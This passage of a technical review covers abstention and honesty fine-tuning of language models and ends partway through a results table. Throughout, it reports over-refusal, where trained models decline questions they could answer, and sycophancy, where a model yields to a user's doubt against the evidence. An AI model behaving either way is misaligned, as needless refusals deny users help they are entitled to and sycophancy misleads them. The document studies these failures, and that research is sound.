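# Preserving general capabilities during abstention and honesty fine-tuning

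## What abstention fine-tuning is and what it can damage

Abstention fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to decline a question instead of guessing at the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, typically with a sentence such as "I don't know". Before this training, developers train the model on a very large body of text, and then on examples of instructions paired with good responses. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the guessing to these examples, because a model that has only seen questions followed by answers learns to produce an answer every time, even about facts it never learned.

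The starting model is the model before abstention fine-tuning. It usually has skills besides answering factual questions, such as solving mathematics problems, coding, following instructions and writing stories. These skills, which the training does not target, are its general capabilities. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the aim of abstention fine-tuning as teaching a model to abstain when it does not know the answer while keeping its accuracy when it does. The model must also keep its general capabilities, a requirement that definition leaves out.

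### From a question to a training example

Zhang and colleagues' paper includes the questions "Where is Lion Air headquartered?" and "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?", with the reference answers Jakarta and physics. Suppose the starting model answers the first question correctly but answers "Music" to the second.

Refusal-aware instruction tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced as R-Tuning, starts from an ordinary dataset of questions with reference answers. The trainer puts each question to the starting model and compares its output with the reference. Questions the model answered correctly go into a "certain" set, and those it got wrong go into an "uncertain" set. The trainer then rewrites each target response according to which set its question is in, and fine-tunes the model on both sets together.

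| | Lion Air question | DuBridge question |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's answer | Jakarta | Music |
| Reference answer | Jakarta | Physics |
| Set | Certain | Uncertain |
| Target if the refusal replaces the answer | Jakarta | I do not know the answer |
| Target if a statement of certainty follows the answer | Jakarta, then "I am sure" | Physics, then "I am unsure" |

The last row is the main version in the original paper. It adds a fixed question after each answer, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and trains the model to complete the reply. Replacement is a variant, R-Tuning-R, which uses 16 different ways of saying that the model doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues preferred to append the certainty because replacement discards correct labels and lets the model either answer or refuse, but not both. Later work used replacement anyway.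 *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines the whole method as changing the response to "I don't know", and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning itself that way. A baseline labelled "R-Tuning" in a recent results table may therefore not be the main method of the 2023 paper.

Zhang and colleagues queried the model once per question, so a single lucky or unlucky output decided the label. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten responses and, in their standard setting, counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. The target for a known question was one of the model's own correct responses. Every other question got the same refusal, which began "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Yang, Chern and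 colleagues (2023) also used a predefined apology as the target in *Alignment for Honesty*. A stricter threshold assigns refusals to more questions and makes the model more cautious. Very similar questions can get opposite labels at any threshold.

The training step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target responses. Let the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ contain a question followed by its target, and let $A$ be the positions that belong to the target. SFT adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

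$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Each term is a penalty on one target token, close to zero when the model already gives that token a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.01 after the DuBridge question, that token adds about 4.6 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The sum excludes the question's own tokens and everything outside the training examples, so it has no term for how the starting model wrote code or told a story.

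### Unanswerable and unknown questions

The DuBridge question is an unknown question for this model, meaning that it has an answer but the model does not reliably produce it. An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as posed, because information is missing or a premise is false. For example, among the test sets in Zhang and colleagues' paper, FalseQA includes a question about why mice can catch cats, and NEC includes one about the lifespan of the Leogoteo, an animal that does not exist.

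Wen and colleagues define answerability as a function $a(x)$ of the query $x$ alone, and confidence as a function $c(x, y)$ of the query and the model's response $y$. A question labelled unanswerable can therefore be used to train any model, but the label "unknown" applies only to one model at one time, so the trainer has to redo the labelling whenever the model changes. Even then the label is a proxy. Yang and colleagues point out that it is hard to look inside a model to see what it knows, so they infer knowledge from correct answers. Any such rule counts a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question as knowledge.

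Studies use both kinds of question, sometimes in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train on unknown questions and also test on unanswerable ones. Other training sets include questions deliberately made unanswerable. Wen and colleagues describe work by Neeman and colleagues that pairs a question with an empty or randomly chosen document and sets "unanswerable" as the desired output. A model can learn to spot a missing document or an impossible animal in the prompt. But nothing in the wording of the DuBridge question distinguishes it from the Lion Air question, so a training choice that works for unanswerable questions may fail for unknown ones.

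### Three kinds of harm

If the trained model now responds to the Lion Air question with "I don't know", that is over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues call such questions "unknown knowns", because the model has the knowledge but responds as if it did not. If it responds "Singapore" instead, it has become worse at answering. It may also still respond "Jakarta" but make new mistakes in arithmetic, or write only one line when asked for a story. This kind of decline in general capabilities is called forgetting.

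An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, separate over-refusal from worse answers by taking the questions that the starting model answered correctly and counting how many the trained model still gets right, gets wrong or declines. Yang and colleagues similarly classify responses as correct, wrong or abstaining before and after training. They exclude changes from correct to wrong from their honesty scores because they attribute these to "catastrophic forgetting", not dishonesty, and track them through accuracy. Both comparisons use only factual questions, so they cannot detect a loss in story-writing. Yang and colleagues run a separate test on requests such as summarisation and creative writing, under the heading of "alignment tax".

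Overall accuracy alone cannot distinguish these harms, because it falls both when a model attempts fewer questions and when its attempts get worse. *DeclineCraft* (2026) therefore scores attempts and accuracy on attempts separately. If the lost accuracy returns on a forced-answer test, where the model must give its best guess, the model still has the answers and has only stopped giving them. Accuracy on attempted questions can overstate improvement, since a model can raise it by declining hard questions without learning anything. Zhang and colleagues control for this by also scoring the starting model on only the questions the tuned model answered.

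### Why one repeated sentence can do so much

Yang and colleagues fine-tune on 8,000 trivia questions. If a trainer replaced half the answers in such a set with the same refusal, that refusal would appear 4,000 times, while an answer like "Jakarta" might appear once. Training on each refusal raises the probability of the same few tokens, so the quickest way to lower the loss is to make the refusal more likely after any short factual question. Learning to refuse only the questions the model would get wrong takes longer. If the model could not tell known from unknown questions, the loss would be lowest when it refused every question with a probability equal to the share of refusals in the data. If the developer always took the most likely output, this model would refuse everything once that share passed one half.

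A fixed refusal wording also concentrates the decision to decline in the first token of the response. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), both refusal sentences start with the same token, and adding a single number to that token's score at the first step makes the model more or less likely to decline. Training can also change that score. If it raises the score for all questions, the model becomes more likely to decline questions it can answer as well as those it can't.

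Worse answers have several plausible causes. Trivia targets are only a word or two long, so the model practises answering without reasoning first. The version of R-Tuning that appends certainty also trains the model on correct answers it did not know, such as "Physics" for DuBridge. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts raised the risk of hallucination. Replacing those answers with refusals avoids this problem but adds more refusals to the data. Cheng and colleagues take the targets for known questions from the model's own correct responses, so the model at least does not have to change its style to keep answering correctly.

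Abstention fine-tuning can cause forgetting because the weights that produce refusals are also used for other tasks, such as mathematics and prose. If the training set includes neither, an update can damage those abilities without increasing the loss. Wen and colleagues observe that abstention datasets tend to contain only a few formats of question and response, so they leave out much of what a model ordinarily does. Refusal may also spread to other requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) suggests that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can suppress its responses broadly if training on knowledge refusals comes afterwards.

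Researchers disagree about how well learned abstention generalises. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. Wen and colleagues contrast this view with Feng and colleagues' finding that abstention tuning did not generalise well across domains and models, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) repeats the doubt. Generalisation affects the potential damage as well as the benefit, because a model that learns to abstain on new subjects may also refuse mistakenly on them.

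### Means of limiting the harm

The most direct remedy is to change the training data. A trainer can adjust the share of refusals, choose more carefully which questions get them, vary their wording, or add ordinary instructions with full responses so that the model also practises answering. Replay mixes in data similar to the model's earlier training data, so that the loss still partly depends on the old skills.

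Another approach penalises the model for changing during training. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another. A KL penalty adds the divergence between the trained model and the starting model to the training objective, weighted by the KL coefficient, β. A large β preserves the starting model's behaviour indiscriminately, including its tendency to guess, so the trainer has to choose a value low enough for the model to learn to refuse.

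Adapters restrict which weights training changes. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainer freezes the original weights and trains only a small low-rank correction to them.

On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model instead of fixed targets. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores these samples and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so training mostly shifts probability among responses the model might already have given. A ternary reward suits abstention well because it scores correct answers highest, wrong answers lowest, and abstentions in between. An and Xu combine methods. They have the model write an answer and then mark it "sure" or "unsure", and they treat "unsure" as abstention. They reward marks that match how often the same answer recurs among the model's other samples, and their objective also includes a KL penalty.

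### Honesty training against sycophancy

Developers use much the same methods to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) use the example claim that 1 + 1 = 956446. A sycophantic model rejects the claim when asked about it on its own, but endorses it when the prompt adds that the user, a professor of mathematics, agrees with it. Training against sycophancy need not involve any refusals, so its side effects are only indirect evidence about abstention training.

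Wei and colleagues build true and false claims from public datasets and attach a user's opinion that has no bearing on the truth. They then test the starting model on each claim without the opinion, much as in R-Tuning. They discard the claims the model gets wrong instead of relabelling them, because they reason that it would only learn to agree or disagree at random on claims it cannot judge. Before fine-tuning, they mix five parts of the remaining data with one part of the instruction data from the models' earlier training, which is a form of replay.

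In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's own response to a neutral prompt as the training target for the same prompt with a user's mistaken opinion added. They generate these responses afresh for each model because targets from an older, weaker model can reduce its abilities. The method is not strictly on-policy, since the sampling happens once, before training starts. Other work updates only some of the model's weights. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) uses *pinpoint tuning*, which updates only selected attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) updates only selected neurons.

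This training has its own counterpart to over-refusal, in which a model that has learned to keep its answer when challenged may keep it even when the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding from rational updating. In its example of unsupported yielding, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician but switches to "poet" when the user merely expresses doubt. In its example of rational updating, a model credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changes its answer to Max Bruch after reading a reference note. The paper measures yielding only on questions the model initially answered correctly, and updating only on those it initially got wrong.

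## How the damage is measured and how large it is

Researchers measure the damage from abstention fine-tuning by running the same tests on the model before and after training. Everything else, including the prompt, must stay the same for the difference in scores to show the effect of training. Some tests should forbid abstention, and others should cover skills such as coding and writing. Training runs vary by chance, so a careful study repeats the training with several random seeds. A study that compares two methods should do so when both models abstain on the same share of the questions they ought to decline, because otherwise a method that hardly abstains will look harmless.

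### Early measurements

In January 2024, Cheng and colleagues reported a large amount of over-refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They trained it on trivia questions and tested it on 11,313 others. They counted a question as known only if the starting model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, and 45.05% of the test questions qualified. After SFT, the model declined 19.24% of the test questions despite their being known, which is about 43% of the known questions. Under such a strict rule, few of these can have been lucky guesses.

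With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, correct answers rose from 28.57% of the test after SFT to 39.30%, but correct refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%. Part of the recovery therefore came from abstaining less. Correct answers and correct refusals together still rose on this test, but on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they fell from 69.92% after SFT to 66.51% after DPO.

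Yang and colleagues found less over-refusal in the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model. Their trained models declined between 9.94% and 15.89% of the trivia questions that the starting model had answered correctly, depending on the training method. Part of the difference is probably due to a looser rule for deciding what the model knows, since their simplest method counted a question as known if one response in ten was correct.

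Yang and colleagues also trained a control model on the same 8,000 questions, with the reference answer in place of every refusal. On 1,000 easy questions that the starting model answered perfectly, the control model never abstained, but its accuracy fell to 87.70%. The models trained to abstain kept at least 95.90%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the control model learned to make up answers, because about a quarter of its training examples had answers it was unlikely to know. Comparing the abstaining models only with the starting model would mix this effect of further training on trivia with the effect of the refusals.

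### Refusals that come from the prompt

Changing the prompt can cause over-refusal without any training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three commercial models on logic questions whose correct answer was always "True" or "False". Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the questions. The paper calls this "Abstention Inflation". The models chose the third option almost as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", and one response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. An extra option had little effect on ordinary four-option questions about subjects such as science and medicine.

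The researchers then ran a forced-answer test. They took the questions on which the models had abstained, removed the third option and asked again. The models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but chose not to, although guessing alone would give 50%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of these questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

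$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66, \qquad k = 0.32.$$

On this assumption, the models knew the answers to only about a third of the questions they declined, and abstaining on the rest was reasonable. The models averaged about 79% on the full set when they had no third option, so the questions they declined were harder than average. A forced-answer test on open questions such as trivia needs much less correction, because a random guess is almost never right.

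Ling and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. The two smallest models chose "Unknown" more often after tuning, while the gap mostly closed in the two largest. The study did not test abstention fine-tuning, and instruction tuning changes many things at once, so the results do not show that examples of abstention caused the change.

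Whether training appears to help or harm can depend on the prompt used to test the starting model. Yang and colleagues' starting model answered 73.71% of trivia questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, but 64.70% with a prompt that invited it to apologise if it didn't know the answer. Their models trained to abstain scored between 68.88% and 73.34%, so training appears to lower accuracy by up to 4.8 points relative to the first figure but raise it by at least 4.2 points relative to the second.

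### Comparing methods at the same level of abstention

The results below are from Yang and colleagues' trivia test. In the last method, the trainer samples ten responses to each question and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so the training targets for a single question can include both correct answers and refusals.

| Model | Declined, of questions it would otherwise get wrong | Declined, of questions the starting model got right | Accuracy |
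|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 0% | 73.71% |
| Control trained on reference answers | 0% | 0% | 71.47% |
| Starting model with permission to abstain | 33.77% | 12.50% | 64.70% |
| One answer or refusal per question | 47.70% | 9.94% | 71.30% |
| Answers with confidence as a number | 61.11% | 12.38% | 69.80% |
| Answers with confidence in words | 58.91% | 10.68% | 73.34% |
| Ten responses per question | 67.72% | 15.89% | 68.88% |

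No method can beat the starting model on over-refusal alone, because the starting model never abstains. The last method has the most over-refusal, at 15.89%, but it also prevents the most wrong answers. It is therefore not necessarily worse than the method with 9.94%, which declined far fewer of the questions it should have. Training the model to state its confidence in words was better than the prompt alone in all three columns, so that comparison needs no adjustment.

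The opposite mistake is to measure only correct abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They measured recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. They focused on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. Focusing on recall is risky after abstention fine-tuning, because a model that refuses everything has perfect recall.

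A single combined score doesn't solve the problem either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to just 4.95%, against 72%. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate doesn't penalize it. Composite scores, such as the Truthful Helpfulness Score, have to choose how much weight to give each measure.

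Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead compare methods at the same *coverage* $c$, the share of questions answered. They then look at the *risk* $r$, the share of those answers that are wrong. Let $r_0$ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. They show that

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model got wrong.

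For example, suppose a starting model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. After training, it declines 300, of which it previously got 240 wrong and 60 right. Among the 700 it still answers, it corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Errors fall from 400 to $400 - 240 - 30 + 10 = 140$, so the risk is $140/700 = 20\%$. The formula gives the same result with $r_0 = 0.4$, $c = 0.7$, $G_{\text{dis}} = 0.8$ and $G_{\text{ans}} = 20/700$. The 60 correct answers that the model now withholds are over-refusals. The 10 new mistakes are a separate harm that $G_{\text{ans}}$ partly hides, because its value would be the same with 60 corrections and 40 new mistakes. A study of damage should therefore report the number of over-refusals and the number of new mistakes.

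The researchers used this formula to examine TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. $G_{\text{ans}}$ was positive for all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, averaging 5.07%. Abstention training can therefore improve answers overall on the kind of question it uses. But training models only to answer correctly, and leaving abstention to a separate confidence estimator, gave an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. TruthRL's better answers probably came from practice on the task, so they don't suggest that mathematics or prose would improve too.

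Two models can answer the same number of questions while one of them declines the wrong ones, so matching coverage does not ensure that correct abstention matches. Correct abstention is more useful to hold fixed when studying damage, because it is what the training is meant to improve. A researcher can train each method at several settings, plot correct abstention against over-refusal or coding performance, and compare the curves at the same level of correct abstention. Some methods are hard to vary this way. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage barely changed.

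### Three trained models on DeclineCraft

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro of Purdue University built *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark from October 2026, to measure correct abstention and willingness to answer separately. They wrote 700 answerable questions from a copy of the Minecraft Wiki dated 31 March 2025, and 300 more from pages that first appeared after that date. Models can search only the older pages, so they can't look up, for example, that copper horse armour provides 4 armour points. The researchers call these 300 questions "unanswerable", though they are closer to unknown questions because they do have answers. They also tested the models on the 300 questions without any wiki pages, and found no evidence that the models had learned the new material in training.

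In the main test, each model receives five wiki passages along with the question. Another model classifies the response as an abstention, an attempt at an answer, or a claim that the item does not exist. Only an admission of missing knowledge counts as correct abstention. The classifications matched the majority view of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled responses. For the answerable questions, three further judge models score each response 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct, and 0 if it is wrong or an abstention.

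The researchers tested 27 general-purpose models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. They also tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instruction models. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained with preference optimisation to answer only from the supplied documents. Abstain-R1 3B was trained with reinforcement learning to answer "I don't know" and state what information is missing.

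| Model | Prompt | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 3B | Standard | 35.7% | about 98% |
| Trust-Align 3B | Standard | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Starting model, 7B | Standard | 57.0% | about 96% |
| Trust-Align 7B | Standard | 89.7% | 42.7% |
| Starting model, 3B | Abstain-R1's template | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | Abstain-R1's template | 87.7% | 73.1% |

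The two approximate figures are each starting model's accuracy on all answerable questions divided by its accuracy on those it attempted. The 40 other configurations all attempted at least 78.7% of answerable questions, so the Trust-Align models attempted unusually few. Their accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% (3B) and from 57.9% to 24.5% (7B).

The Trust-Align models were less accurate than their starting models on the questions they attempted. The 3B starting model scored 49.1% over all 700 questions and 43.2% on the 395 that Trust-Align 3B declined, so it must have scored about 57% on the other 305, where Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2%. The same calculation for the 7B models gives about 65% before training and 57.4% after. With about 300 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the 3B model's fall could be chance. Scoring each model only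 on the questions it attempted makes accuracy look similar before and after training (50.3% and 52.2% for the 3B model, 60.5% and 57.4% for the 7B), but the trained models attempted easier questions. Over-refusal accounts for about nine tenths of the lost accuracy in both models. A test that forced the trained models to answer the declined questions would show how many they can still answer correctly.

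The benchmark is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it allows a model to use its own knowledge, while Trust-Align was trained to abstain if the documents lack the answer. But this difference would explain only a few of the refusals, since the search found the passage containing the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions.

Abstain-R1 shows why the prompt has to stay the same when measuring the effect of training. The trained model abstained correctly 52 percentage points more often than the starting model did with the standard prompt. The template alone, with no training, accounts for 40 of those points and most of the fall in attempts. With the template held fixed, training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by 2.8 points, a fairly good trade-off.

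*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that its model answers more questions correctly than the 3B model it was trained from, with only a modest increase in false refusals. On DeclineCraft, the trained model was less accurate, at 44.9% against 49.1% for the starting model with the standard prompt. Its training did not include retrieved documents, so its success on the paper's own tests may not carry over to a system that uses retrieval.

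Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along a trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. They point out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, matches Abstain-R1's correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of answerable questions. The 3B starting model was far from the best available trade-off, since one Gemma 4 configuration attempted 97.9% of answerable questions and abstained correctly on 73.7% of unanswerable ones. But these comparisons are between different models, many of them larger than 3B, so they don't show whether training improved the small model's own trade-off. The fixed-template comparison suggests that it did for Abstain-R1.

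### Skills other than answering questions

DeclineCraft contains only questions about Minecraft. In Yang and colleagues' separate test on requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10. The starting model averaged 8.62, the model trained to state its confidence in words averaged 8.61, and the model trained on ten responses per question averaged 8.56. Scores from a second judge model, Auto-J, differed by no more than 0.04.

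These results suggest that the training did not cause severe damage, but a rating out of ten may miss small losses, such as a slightly duller story. They also cannot replace tests on mathematics or coding problems with answers that a program can check. The helpfulness results do not include the simplest training method, which uses one fixed refusal for every unknown question.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) includes a test of this kind for models that read images. In one test condition, SFT and a preference-training method called ORPO raised refusal rates to between 83.9% and 94.9%. The researchers detected no change in accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, "at the available precision". This result only rules out losses large enough for the test to detect.

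The size of a detectable loss depends mainly on the number of questions. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

HumanEval, a common coding benchmark, has 164 problems, so at a score of 85% the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. A two-point fall is about three problems, which could easily be chance. GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, has 1,319 problems in its test set, so at the same score the standard error is about 1 point, and a two-point fall is about 26 problems.

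Comparing the two models problem by problem gives a more precise estimate from the same benchmark, since problems that both solve or both fail add no noise to the difference. If training loses $b$ problems and gains $g$ on a benchmark of $n$ problems, the standard error of the change is roughly $\sqrt{b+g}/n$. If a model loses 8 HumanEval problems and gains 5, its score falls by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 2.2. If it loses 65 GSM8K problems and gains 39, its score falls by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is much better evidence of damage.

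Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs. If three runs with different seeds lower a score by 0, 2 and 4 points, the average loss is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, however many problems the benchmark has. Adding benchmarks makes a study more likely to catch a real loss, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. The reinforcement learning method Binary RAR, for example, was tested on ten benchmarks. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

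Evaluators should also remeasure abstention when they run general benchmarks, because training that improves one can harm the other. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than their ordinary counterparts, even on mathematics and science questions with missing information. In their tests of Tülu 3, which has published checkpoints from each training stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also reduced abstention. Adding mathematics problems to protect a model's mathematical ability may therefore undo some of the abstention that the rest of the training produced.

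## The share of unanswerable questions in the training data

A model keeps guessing if too few of its training questions are unanswerable, and declines questions it could have answered if too many are. Researchers have tried shares from zero to one half, mostly on models with 1.5 billion to 12 billion parameters.

### How the share moves the point of abstention

Imagine a classifier that estimates the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstains when this is above one half. Let $x$ be the question, let $U$ and $A$ stand for "unanswerable" and "answerable", and let $\pi$ be the share of unanswerable questions in real use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the question is unanswerable are

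$$\frac{P(U \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid U)}{P(x \mid A)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common this question is among unanswerable questions with how common it is among answerable ones. The second gives the odds before anyone reads the question. Suppose the trainer uses a share $\rho$ instead of $\pi$, but the questions of each kind still look like the ones in real use. Then only the second fraction changes, and an ideal classifier trained on this data multiplies the true odds by

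$$m = \frac{\rho/(1-\rho)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

For example, suppose 10% of real questions are unanswerable, but 50% of the training questions are. The prior odds that a question is unanswerable rise from 1/9 to 1, so $m = 9$. A question with a 20% chance of being unanswerable has true odds of 0.25, but the classifier estimates them at 2.25, a probability of about 69%. It therefore abstains, although four out of five such questions have an answer. The table shows the results for other training shares, still assuming that 10% of real questions are unanswerable.

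| Share in training | Estimate for a question with a true chance of 20% | True chance above which the classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 49% | 21% |
| 50% | 69% | 10% |

It can still be sensible to train on a larger share of unanswerable questions than the classifier will see in real use. If an invented answer does nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, the classifier should abstain whenever the true chance that a question is unanswerable is above 10%. When the real share is 10%, a training share of 50% has exactly this effect. The developer can also undo the resulting shift in the classifier's estimates after training by dividing its odds that a question is unanswerable by nine.

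In this calculation, the share changes how cautious the classifier is but not how well it tells the two kinds of question apart, so every extra correct abstention comes with some risk of over-refusal. The fine-tuned models in *DeclineCraft* showed this kind of trade-off.

This is an idealisation rather than a result about language models. A language model has tendencies from earlier training, and a short run of fine-tuning may not change them enough to match the new odds. Unanswerable questions written for training may also differ from those users ask, which would change the first fraction too. And some training methods don't teach the model to estimate probabilities.

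### Training with no unanswerable questions

The ideal classifier never abstains if its training data has no unanswerable questions. Language models trained on such data can abstain much less often, though they don't always stop completely. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. This training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people.

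*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports a similar loss. Training only on solvable problems raised accuracy on them from 15.9% to 39.6%, but detection of unsolvable problems fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. The paper's full method, which adds unsolvable problems and trains for longer, reached 51.3% accuracy and 58.9% detection. A model can therefore improve at both relative to its starting point, even if there is a trade-off between them at the end of training. The models in *Omni-Persona* (2026), which handle text, images and audio, also answered more and abstained less after reinforcement learning that rewarded only finding and using the right evidence.

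### Making solvable problems unanswerable

To restore abstention, Song and colleagues created a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite them. The prompt described five kinds of change:

- deleting a necessary fact
- making a fact vague
- adding an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces cans "every 0 minutes"
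- asking about a person or object that the problem never mentions
- removing the question itself

The prompt also told o3-mini to try solving each new version and, if it succeeded, to change the problem again. The model could leave a problem unchanged if no reasonable change would work.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and then erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7, from a list that ran from 1 to 69. The altered version doesn't mention that the numbers start from 1, so 37 is also possible, from a list that ran from 27 to 44. A model trained without SUM assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with SUM identified that the starting number and the length of the list were missing, and answered "I don't know".

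Two of the researchers checked 300 random rewrites and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's to be correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. The problems were hard to judge, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). About 13% of the "unanswerable" training problems are therefore faulty. Some of these may be solvable, so raising SUM's share of the training data can add wrong labels as well as make the model more cautious. If all the faulty problems are solvable, 1.3% of the training problems teach the model to refuse something it could solve when SUM makes up 10% of the data, and 6.5% do when it makes up half.

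### What the reward favours

Each problem comes with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer. The model scores 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or for writing "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise, so a needless refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Later methods reward abstaining differently, but with this reward, the share of unanswerable problems largely determines whether refusing scores higher on average than answering.

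Let $q$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, judging from its text, and let $s$ be the chance that the model would solve it if it is answerable. Answering earns $(1-q)s$ on average, and refusing earns $q$. Refusing therefore pays more when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > s.$$

This means $q$ must be above 47% for an easy problem with $s = 0.9$, but only above 20% for a hard problem with $s = 0.25$. A higher share of unanswerable questions raises $q$ for every problem, so the model has an incentive to give up on hard problems first.

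As with SFT, a model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would do better to refuse everything once the share of unanswerable problems was high enough. Here, 50% is enough unless the model gets every answerable problem right.

### Results with 10% unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues tested two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Each run lasted 200 steps of 1,024 problems and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

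The next table compares the runs at 0% and 10%. The first three rows give the share of unanswerable questions each model refused, and the rest give accuracy on answerable problems. SelfAware contains factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, refused | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
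| SelfAware, refused | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| SUM test, refused | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| GSM8K, correct | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
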